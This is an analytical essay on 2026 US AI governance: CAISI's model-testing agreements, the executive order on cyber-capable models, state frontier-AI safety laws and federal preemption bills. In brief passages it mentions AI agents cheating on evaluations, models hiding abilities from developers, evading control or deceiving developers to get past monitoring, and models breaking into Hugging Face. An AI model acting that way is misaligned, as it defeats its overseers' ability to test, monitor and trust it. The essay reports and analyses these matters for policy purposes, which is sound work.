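By late April 2026, Anthropic had given about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the model from everyone else because of the model's hacking ability.

Officials wanted both to use Anthropic's Mythos model and to restrict it. The NSA was using it to search for vulnerabilities in Microsoft products, while the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from roughly 50 companies to 120. The Pentagon was trying to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not permit "all lawful use" of its technology. Platformer describes the result as nonsensical, with some officials phasing out Anthropic's models over six months while others tried to get agencies more access to them.

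The quarrel also affected CAISI. In April the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its director, then pushed him out after four days. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* gives his ties to Anthropic as the reason. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of companies to five. The official announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, contains more about how the testing works than any earlier public account:

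- CAISI can examine models before and after their public release.
- Developers often hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards. If a tester only sees a model refuse a dangerous request, she learns that the safeguard works, but not what the model could do for someone who got past it.
- The agreements allow tests in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.
- CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that remained unreleased.

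Most of those evaluations must have happened before the Mythos alarm, under an administration that said it had no patience for safety. This is the best piece of evidence against premise 4.

### A voluntary and largely secret framework

Trump's advisers were also preparing an executive order. In late May the White House invited technology executives to a signing, then abruptly postponed it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June. That text, Executive Order 14409, sets up a four-step process.

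1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) build a classified set of tests for hacking ability. They had 60 days to do so.
2. They set a threshold, and the director of the NSA decides which models cross it and count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies running critical infrastructure, so that they can strengthen their defences before everyone else gets it.

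Before Trump signed the order, his advisers shortened the wait it imposed. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The advisers also added the commerce secretary, whose department houses CAISI, to the list of officials to consult. The director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, also has a consulting role, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. But the NSA has the power to decide.

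The framework is voluntary on paper. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models (quoted in Built In, *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*). The framework is also mostly secret. On 3 August, two days after the 60-day deadline, a White House official announced that the tests were final but did not immediately explain what they would measure or how the results would be reported (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). More than a month later, the White House had still not published the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

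Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, points to some continuity between the new order and the voluntary commitments that Biden's White House obtained from developers in 2023. The new order differs more from Biden's own executive order.

| | Biden's order (2023) | Trump's order (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
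| How a model qualifies | Public threshold, mainly based on computing power used in training | Classified threshold, based on tests of hacking ability |
| What companies do | Report training plans, security and test results | Give the government early access |
| Obligation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Main agencies | Commerce Department | NSA, Treasury and CISA |

The new order is better designed than Biden's in one respect. Biden's drafters had to base their threshold on computing power, but by 2026 officials could base one on a model's test results, which covers small dangerous models and exempts large harmless ones. However, they did this only for hacking, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, or that hid its abilities from its developer, would not qualify as a covered frontier model unless it was also good at hacking.

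The change of attitude extended to the government's own use of AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes a memorandum that, unlike earlier guidance, requires rigorous testing of AI systems across the national security agencies. The memorandum still warns against unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

### CAISI loses ground

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* presents the pause as part of a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees.

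Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, defended CAISI in a letter to two of Trump's senior advisers. Budd (2026) praised the centre's staff as a trusted resource for American developers and asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and, as far as possible, keep publishing. Nobody had organised voters to defend the institute, and no party had adopted it. Budd supported it, even though Biden had founded it, mainly because it was useful in the competition with China. He cited its findings of security flaws in the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

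The pause was either partial or temporary. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June, a week after the reported instruction, and NIST's page lists a CAISI assessment of it. The two DeepSeek evaluations that Budd mentioned, from September 2025 and May 2026, also concerned Chinese models. The results of tests on unreleased American models are mostly not public. This secrecy may be justified, since companies would be less willing to hand over a model without safeguards if CAISI might publish its weaknesses, but it means that outsiders cannot check the quality of much of the testing.

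CAISI also played little part in two decisions that summer. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing national security. In *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 张 notes that CAISI was not central to the affair, even though its job is to judge models' dangers. In July the White House launched "Gold Eagle", a clearing house for software vulnerabilities, but did not name CAISI among the many agencies that would take part.

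Fall resigned as CAISI director on 20 July after three months, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over temporarily (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October, Trump named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and one of his deputies is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had called the ideology behind AI safety dystopian. According to the list in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (Yildirim 2026), none of the four comes from the Commerce Department. The force also has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so the next president could abolish it as easily as Trump abolished Biden's reporting rule.

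Still, CAISI kept producing work. On 28 October Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 questions, developed with the centre, about chemistry that has both beneficial and harmful uses. It is meant to measure how much a model helps a novice and where its safeguards fail. The roughly 30 advanced models Scale tested typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent. Models usually answered even the questions they had identified as having a possible harmful use, and whether they answered did not depend on how they rated the risk against the benefit. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) quotes Max Fenkell, a Scale executive, saying that governments need their own tests because models learn the widely shared ones. Scale therefore kept these questions away from the models.

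DualChem is useful evidence about what survived because its roots go back to the Biden years. Fenkell dates the idea to Scale's dealings with the AI Safety Institute when the institute was new. The partners announced a formal agreement in February 2025, the month of Vance's speech in Paris, and published their first result 20 months later. The government chose chemistry as the subject. The project therefore continued through the reversal and produced a test for one of the dangers that Trump's order leaves out.

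### Pressure without a law

CAISI can't compel anyone to do anything, which is the usual complaint about it. A developer can refuse to sign an agreement or ignore what the testers find. The same was true of the institute under Biden.

The government as a whole has much more power than CAISI. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), another law firm's analysis, calls the June order a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications". Skadden suggests that developers consider allowing for 30 days of government access in their release plans. The Anthropic episode shows why a company might not feel free to refuse. By 张's account, the Commerce Department used a little-known export control to force the two models off the market. It lifted the ban at the end of June, once Lutnick was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plan. The department didn't need an AI safety statute to do this,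 and Trump posted in September that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies".

This power is easy to abuse. Platformer reports fears that officials could block models whose answers they consider "woke", or use reviews to extract favours from companies. The June order doesn't create a licence that officials could withhold, but the government's treatment of Anthropic is not reassuring. Within five months, the Pentagon blacklisted the company over a contract dispute, the administration removed CAISI's director because he had worked at Anthropic, and the Commerce Department restricted the company's best models. The restrictions may have been justified, since a model that can break into computer systems is a security problem. But because the criteria are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a decision is fair or vindictive.

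The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the order's weakness lies in its design. The director of the NSA helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and then decides which models meet it, and nobody outside the agencies checks for mistakes. The order also doesn't specify how a company becomes a trusted partner, although trusted partners get early access to the most advanced models. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory act as independent assessors, since they already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. Either change would take some time, but the federation considers the delay manageable.

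The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that the administration has gutted agencies, contradicted itself on regulation and shown itself open to outside interests, and that this undermines trust in any oversight it conducts. If that is right, the return of testing is worth less than it appears, and advocates who helped build the testing bodies have to accept that people they distrust now run them. That danger was foreseeable in 2023, because any government body set up to test AI would also come under later presidents.

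### Whether Mythos would have produced a testing body anyway

CAISI's survival counts in favour of the turn to governance only if the United States would otherwise have had no such body, or a worse or later one. Most of what alarmed officials in 2026 had nothing to do with the AI safety field's earlier efforts. Mythos could hack, bankers worried, and the Treasury became involved. The NSA had its own experts and was using the model before CAISI signed its new agreements. When Trump's advisers designed a permanent system, they gave the main role to the NSA. The government would therefore probably have tested advanced models for hacking ability by late 2026 even if the AI Safety Institute had never existed.

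The Commerce Department would also have had earlier work to build on. NIST was already drafting guidance on managing AI risks in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and GovAI was among those who commented on it.

But the earlier work probably saved the government time. The institute opened in November 2023 and signed its first agreements nine months later. In 2026, CAISI signed agreements with three more companies within weeks of the alarm over Mythos. It used a type of agreement it had already negotiated and staff who had completed dozens of tests. If a new body, working quickly, had needed six months to reach the same position, its agreements would have come around November, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July and after the September warnings.

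How much this head start is worth depends on timelines. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was a 70 percent chance that Mythos would have led to an equivalent body after a six-month delay, and a 30 percent chance that it would have led to none before 2029. From May through December 2026, a government without the earlier effort could then expect 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 months of such testing instead of eight, so the earlier effort would deserve credit for about 82 percent of the testing in that period. By the end of 2028, the government could expect 0.7 × 26 = 18.2 months instead of 32, and the credit would fall to 43 percent. A head start matters most to people who think the next year or two will be decisive, but they also had the least reason in 2023 to expect that a new institute would mature in time.

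The kind of agency matters as well as when it was created. An agency created in response to Mythos would probably have been a classified cyber unit, because hacking was the immediate problem. CAISI is a civilian body that publishes some of its work, talks to outside researchers and covers biology and chemistry. It has also studied how AI agents cheat on evaluations and written about this on its research blog. That work is closer to the AI safety field's worries about deceptive models than anything in Trump's order. These differences are the most plausible lasting benefit of the 2023 effort inside the US government, but the White House has treated them as dispensable since June.

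After the Anthropic ban, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an industry-led standards body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. 张 points out that this is close to what CAISI was supposed to be. Hassabis evidently did not think CAISI was enough, though he had signed an agreement with it a month or two earlier.

### Where the expertise went

Officials can cancel an order quickly, but the people who know how to test models keep that knowledge. Officials can still dismiss them or give them reasons to leave. Fall is now a vice president at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which announced his appointment in October (CSIS, 2026). The government can still ask for his advice, but he no longer makes decisions there.

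The case of Burns is more worrying for the field. He had the technical background that a testing centre needs, and he lost the job because of it. If officials treat experience at a safety-minded company as disloyalty, many people the field trained for government will have trouble working in the executive branch before 2029, though they can still work in Congress, state governments and think tanks. The change of president probably mattered a good deal to Horizon Institute fellows in federal agencies, but it need not have mattered much to those in congressional offices.

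Training continued after the reversal and in some places grew. GovAI (2026), one of the field's oldest and largest policy groups, announced in November that it had opened a permanent office in Washington within the past year. Since its founding at Yale in 2016, it had published work on American policy and sent comments to federal agencies, and its alumni had taken jobs at Washington think tanks. But it had no permanent staff in the city before the office opened, including throughout the window of 2023 and 2024.

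GovAI's three-month, full-time fellowship in Washington took 13 people in autumn 2025 and 17 in summer 2026. GovAI also runs a part-time programme for people who already work in Congress, the executive branch and think tanks. Three groups had finished it by November and a fourth was due to finish in December. GovAI has five researchers working on US policy and hopes to have dozens in the coming years.

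These figures measure effort more than influence, but they show that the reversal did not stop the supply of people with some training in AI policy, and that at least one major organisation responded by investing more. GovAI's recent research also suits the present government. Its subjects include American jobs, the economics of data centres, obstacles to the military's use of AI, and the danger of AI-assisted attacks on the power grid. Only the last is close to the catastrophic risks that brought most people into the field. A sceptic could call this drift away from those risks, but it could also be a sensible way to become useful to officials who would not read a report on AI takeover.

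Leicht blamed the overreaction to Mythos on a lack of capacity in government. But CAISI had tested more than 40 models or versions of models by then, and the officials who ordered the June ban did not make CAISI central to their decision. Part of the problem was that the government did not use the experts it already had, and more experts would not have helped much in 2026 if they were in the wrong offices.

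### Britain and the European Union

Britain's institute had an easier time and remained a working laboratory under governments of two parties. It had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with the American institute in 2024. When Trump's officials began discussing a formal review of new models in the spring of 2026, people in the administration and the industry told the New York Times that it might resemble a system under development in Britain, where several government bodies check models against safety standards. American officials who had rejected Britain's approach in Paris were now considering copying part of it. Counting only American institutions would miss this benefit of the turn to governance.

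Unlike the other two, the EU's AI Office has legal powers behind it. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them if they break the rules, so the office doesn't depend on companies' goodwill or a friendly president. In the United States, Senator Hawley said in September that the administration was testing models "informally". He told Roll Call that he was glad of it but wanted a law to make sure it continued.

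## State laws, federal preemption and the bills before Congress

Congress has not passed the law that Hawley asked for, but California, New York and Illinois have laws that make developers of the most capable models publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents. All three bills became law after Trump returned to office, so advocates won them during the political reversal. That counts against premise 4, the claim that the reversal destroyed most of the governance bet's gains. How strongly it counts depends on what the laws achieve and whether Congress overrides them.

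### From a veto to three state laws

California's law grew out of Senate Bill 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote the bill with backing from three advocacy groups, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model. Outside auditors would have checked compliance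 every year, and the attorney general could have sued.

The technology trade association CCIA, in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), attributes the veto partly to Newsom's concern that the bill was too broadly written. Newsom then asked a group of academics, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, for advice. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Supporters of regulation had some influence too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the group produced, lists Yoshua Bengio and GovAI's Markus Anderljung among the reviewers of its draft. The report recommends a "trust but verify" approach and takes no position on any particular bill.

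Wiener acted on the report within weeks by adding transparency duties for developers and stronger protection for whistleblowers to SB 53, a bill he had already introduced (Carnegie Endowment, July 2025). He left out SB 1047's provisions on developers' liability. The state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

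Newsom's stated reasons for his veto of SB 1047 don't explain why he signed SB 53. He had complained that a law aimed at the largest models would give the public false confidence, yet SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. He had also objected that SB 1047 didn't consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and SB 53 gives this no more weight. The difference was that SB 53 required less of companies. They must explain their safety practices, but the bill left out the SB 1047 provisions that could have stopped a release.

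New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed in the same way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it in December after she and the legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut the fines and brought the text close to California's. The Illinois legislature passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in 2026. It went further than the other two by requiring outside audits, which Wiener had given up in California. A federal proposal followed shortly afterward, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with the state laws.

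| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of those models | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
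| Plan for managing catastrophic risk | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

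CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and modest ones that matched what companies already did became law.

### What a duty to disclose can do

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* makes a similar point about SB 53, saying the law largely codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow. Many of those practices grew out of voluntary promises that advocates had sought from companies. A company could drop such a promise when it became expensive, but SB 53 requires large developers to follow the plans they publish, and to publish any important change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

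The laws also cover models that evade human control, a concern that Washington had dropped. Neither CAISI's 2025 list of duties nor Trump's 2026 order includes it. California's definition of catastrophic risk does, and The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes this with some amusement at the idea of a "semi-sentient" model. The definition applies only to harm that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage.

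Companies still write their own plans. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who calls himself an "AI safety guy", writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that xAI satisfies the law with a bare document describing its practices in general terms, even though its founder, Elon Musk, often warns about extinction. California has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide. New York's financial regulator has some power to write more exact rules, but Bullock doubts that it could supervise Californian software companies closely.

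The fines are small too. A $1 million fine under SB 53 is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. SB 1047's largest fine for a first violation would have been $10 million for the cheapest model it covered and $100 million for a model trained with $1 billion of computing. A large developer might care about the bad publicity from breaking SB 53, but the fine would have little effect on its finances.

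California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois law was not yet in force when Bullock wrote in July, so only California could have enforced a law of this kind in the first half of 2026. The xAI case also suggests that such laws may be hard to enforce, because prosecutors can punish a company for breaking its plan but not for having a vague one.

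SB 53's incident reporting rules are meant to warn the government about models escaping control, but they could miss a clear example because they cover loss of control only if it causes death or injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July would probably not meet that test. It might be reportable under a different heading if a model had deceived its developer to get around monitoring in a way that increased catastrophic risk.

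The computing threshold may also miss dangerous models as developers learn to do more with less computing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in October that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded it, though other large developers would probably cross it soon. DeepSeek's models fell below it, even though CAISI's testers had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models. But starting in 2027, SB 53 requires a yearly state report that should help legislators decide whether to change the threshold.

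In September 2026, eight months after SB 53 took effect, the laws' supporters did not think disclosure had solved the problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the most advanced models could do. The groups were asking for a stronger federal law, so they had a reason to stress how little existing rules achieved.

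These laws therefore probably do little to reduce risk directly. They protect some whistleblowers, give officials information they might otherwise lack and make it harder for companies to abandon promises quietly. None of them would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model if the company had described its risk management accurately and followed its own plan.

### Attempts to override the states

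A federal standard can be a floor or a ceiling for state laws. If it is a floor, every company has to meet it, and states can require more. A ceiling prevents states from requiring more and overrides any stricter laws they already have, which is called preemption. A ceiling spares companies from following fifty sets of rules, but any mistake in the federal standard then applies everywhere.

The most sweeping attempt at preemption came in the summer of 2025, when Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. Congress would have replaced most of those laws with, in Bullock's words, "essentially nothing". On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Fewer senators opposed the idea than that vote suggests, because even Ted Cruz, its main champion, voted for removal after a compromise collapsed. Still, Republicans couldn't pass the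 moratorium even though they controlled both chambers.

AI safety groups can claim only part of the credit. The moratorium would also have blocked laws on deepfakes, children's safety and discrimination, so it alarmed governors and parents' groups who had no interest in frontier models. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* describes Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, as a vocal critic of AI. Leicht had argued that the AI safety field lacked public support and a party of its own. In this case, state safety laws were protected partly because other people wanted to keep different laws.

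The White House tried again in the autumn to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, called the measure controversial and said both sides were "dug in". It also describes a $150 million lobbying contest over state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation was a leading defender of the states, with money from donor networks concerned with AI safety or aligned with effective altruism. The group expected states to respond to new risks much faster than Congress.

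After failing twice in Congress, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his officials considered too burdensome. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the threat worked mainly by making new laws riskier to pass. It did not deter Hochul, who signed the RAISE Act about a week later, or Illinois, whose legislators passed their law the next year. Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule on his first day in office, but three state laws on similar subjects have survived his administration's efforts against them.

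In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House wanted to leave states their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. It argued that states should not regulate how companies develop AI because development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. This is a reasonable argument for federal rules on frontier models, but a weaker one for removing state rules before Congress has written replacements.

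### The price of a federal law

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the most serious offer, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Bullock reports that Mythos helped persuade Trahan.

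The draft included much of what the AI safety field had wanted since 2023. It would have made CAISI a permanent body outside NIST, with $100 million a year and the power to write regulations. Large developers would have had to publish safety plans, report incidents and pay outside organisations to check whether their precautions were adequate. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argued that private checkers licensed by CAISI would adapt faster than a federal regulator.

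Licensing matters because the companies choose and pay their own auditors. Bullock expects the Illinois system to decay because auditors who find fewer problems will attract more customers, and Illinois has few means of disciplining lenient auditors. A federal regulator could revoke an auditor's licence. But the June draft left it unclear what would happen if an auditor reported that a company's precautions were inadequate. It also would have protected whistleblowers only when they reported a violation of federal law, and not when they reported activity that was dangerous but legal.

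In return, Congress would have overridden for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. No earlier federal law uses that phrase, so the main dispute was about how courts would read it. Bullock thinks they would look at what a state law does, whatever its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from mistreated pigs because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state law about chatbots for children could be overridden if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models.

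Opponents attacked this part of the deal. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. Public Citizen, a consumer group quoted by Gizmodo, called the draft a "disastrous proposal" that would trade the states' tools for federal safeguards that did not exist yet.

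Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but he thinks Congress should reject it unless the preemption is narrowed. In his view, existing state laws are too weak to be much of a loss by themselves. The greater loss would be the stronger laws that states might pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, after AI has become more capable and its dangers harder to deny. He also worries that Congress might never return to the subject, leaving the country with rules designed for the models of 2026.

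Whether to take such a deal depends partly on when one expects the most dangerous AI systems to arrive. For someone who expects them after 2030, three years without new state laws is a small sacrifice for a permanent federal regulator, provided Congress lets the restriction expire. The choice is harder for someone who expects them by 2028, because the restriction covers the years that matter most. They would want federal powers immediately but might also want the states free to respond if the Commerce Department did nothing. That fear has some basis. According to Bullock, Lutnick had not publicly changed his sceptical view of AI safety even after Mythos.

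### A narrower bill

On 23 July, Obernolte introduced a smaller bill drawn from the draft, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists Trahan among the bill's five original cosponsors. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) addresses several complaints about the June version.

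Its preemption clause covers only three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how companies manage those risks, and reporting of incidents to governments. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and set terms for their own purchases. This is close to what Bullock had called a very reasonable compromise, in which Congress replaces state safety laws with federal ones on the same subjects. But the clause has no expiry date, so its drafters lengthened the time for which states would lose control of these subjects, even as they reduced the number of laws at risk.

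On one reading of the wording, Congress would also cancel the states' mild laws but leave them free to pass severe ones. SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois act clearly fall within the three subjects. A law like the central provision of SB 1047, which would have stopped companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, does not obviously fall within any of them. Companies would surely argue in court that Congress can't have meant this, and they might win.

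The bill would close the gap in incident reporting, because it counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. It would also define large developers differently, as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. California's main duties depend on $500 million in yearly revenue, so a laboratory that spends heavily but sells little could escape them and still fall under the federal ones. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in development spending over the same period, would face continuing assessments by licensed outside organisations.

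The FRONTIER Act's threshold, though, is more rigid than it looks. The official in charge could raise it from 10²⁶ operations but could not lower it. If developers found ways to train dangerous models with a tenth of the computing, those models would remain outside the law until Congress changed it. The Carnegie Endowment had pointed out this risk in California, and raising the threshold would make it worse.

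The provision most likely to matter in an emergency would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would first issue a provisional order, then a final one lasting up to 90 days, which the secretary could renew on new findings. A developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to show evidence, and could later challenge a final order in federal court. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and an executive who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

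These orders would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, officials acting because of such a risk would have had to publish a final order and tell Congress. An administration might still say it was acting on other grounds, but a company could challenge the restriction in court.

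### The Senate and the November proposals

Senate negotiators considered going further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on talks between Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their draft would have given developers a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also have let the government block some releases, subject to a challenge in court. This would have revived the central idea of SB 1047 two years after Newsom's veto, with senior Republicans now involved in the talks. The draft would have overridden state AI laws, and the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

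The talks stalled within weeks. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said the two sides had not agreed on a bill and that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. Officials' interest had reached its highest point since 2023 but had not produced a law.

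On 19 November, after the election, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of an alternative, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety plans and incident reporting, impose civil penalties and give the government emergency authority to stop dangerous models. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

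The outline contains much of what safety groups had asked the Senate for in September. Their letter, from Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies, called for binding federal standards that would leave stronger state laws in place. Groups well outside the AI safety field also signed it, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. Beyer had said in 2023 that Biden's order would need legislation behind it, and three years later he was still collecting advice on the text.

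Trahan also released a section-by-section summary of her updated FRONTIER Act that day and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its new members take office in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Companies also have less reason to support a federal floor, because they have wanted federal law largely to get rid of state law. Without preemption, the sponsors need some other reason for 60 senators to vote for the bill.

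### What the laws owe to the governance bet

The AI safety field has a stronger claim to credit for the state laws than for CAISI's revival. Banks and intelligence agencies could discover without the field's help that Mythos was good at hacking. State legislators don't usually worry about models deceiving their developers, and the many AI laws they passed without the field's help were on more familiar subjects. SB 1047 came from Wiener and safety groups. Newsom commissioned an expert report after vetoing it, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out its recommendations. New York and Illinois then borrowed heavily from California. Without the push for SB 1047, states would probably have passed no such laws before Mythos, though one might well have done so afterwards.

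SB 1047 therefore looks less like a plain defeat than it did in 2024. The bill failed, but it led Newsom to commission the work behind a weaker law, SB 53, which spread to two more states. Bullock found that the June federal draft had copied some of SB 53's transparency provisions almost word for word. If Congress eventually passes a strong law, this influence may be the state laws' largest effect, but it is too early to credit them with it because no federal bill has passed.

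State laws also gave Democrats something to bargain with. Obernolte accepted audits and a permanent CAISI because he wanted preemption, and he would have had less reason to do so if the states had no laws worth overriding. Mythos made the bargain possible by changing minds in both parties, but it does not explain why Obernolte, a Republican who had supported replacing state laws with almost nothing in 2025, agreed to such a detailed federal system in 2026.

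### Leicht's warning about poisoned wins

In his 2025 essay, Leicht had advised the field to stay out of these fights. He warned against "politically poisoned wins", which feel like progress but make the next, more important fight harder to win. His examples included supporting broad state AI bills and "gearing up for another SB-1047-style fight" in California. If a law drove a few start-ups away, he argued, opponents would blame the safety movement and collect such stories for the next debate in Washington. He thought the reward was too small for the risk, because a law in Texas was very unlikely to do much to shape the arrival of transformative AI. He even suggested that the movement might gain credibility by distancing itself from this kind of legislation.

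Part of this held up well. The New Republic reports that California's law immediately became a top target in Washington, and donors spent heavily on the fight over state laws. The direct effect on companies has also been modest, as Leicht expected. But the moratorium passed the House months before Newsom signed SB 53, and it covered nearly all kinds of state AI laws. The campaign against state laws would have gone ahead even if safety groups had not sought legislation in California.

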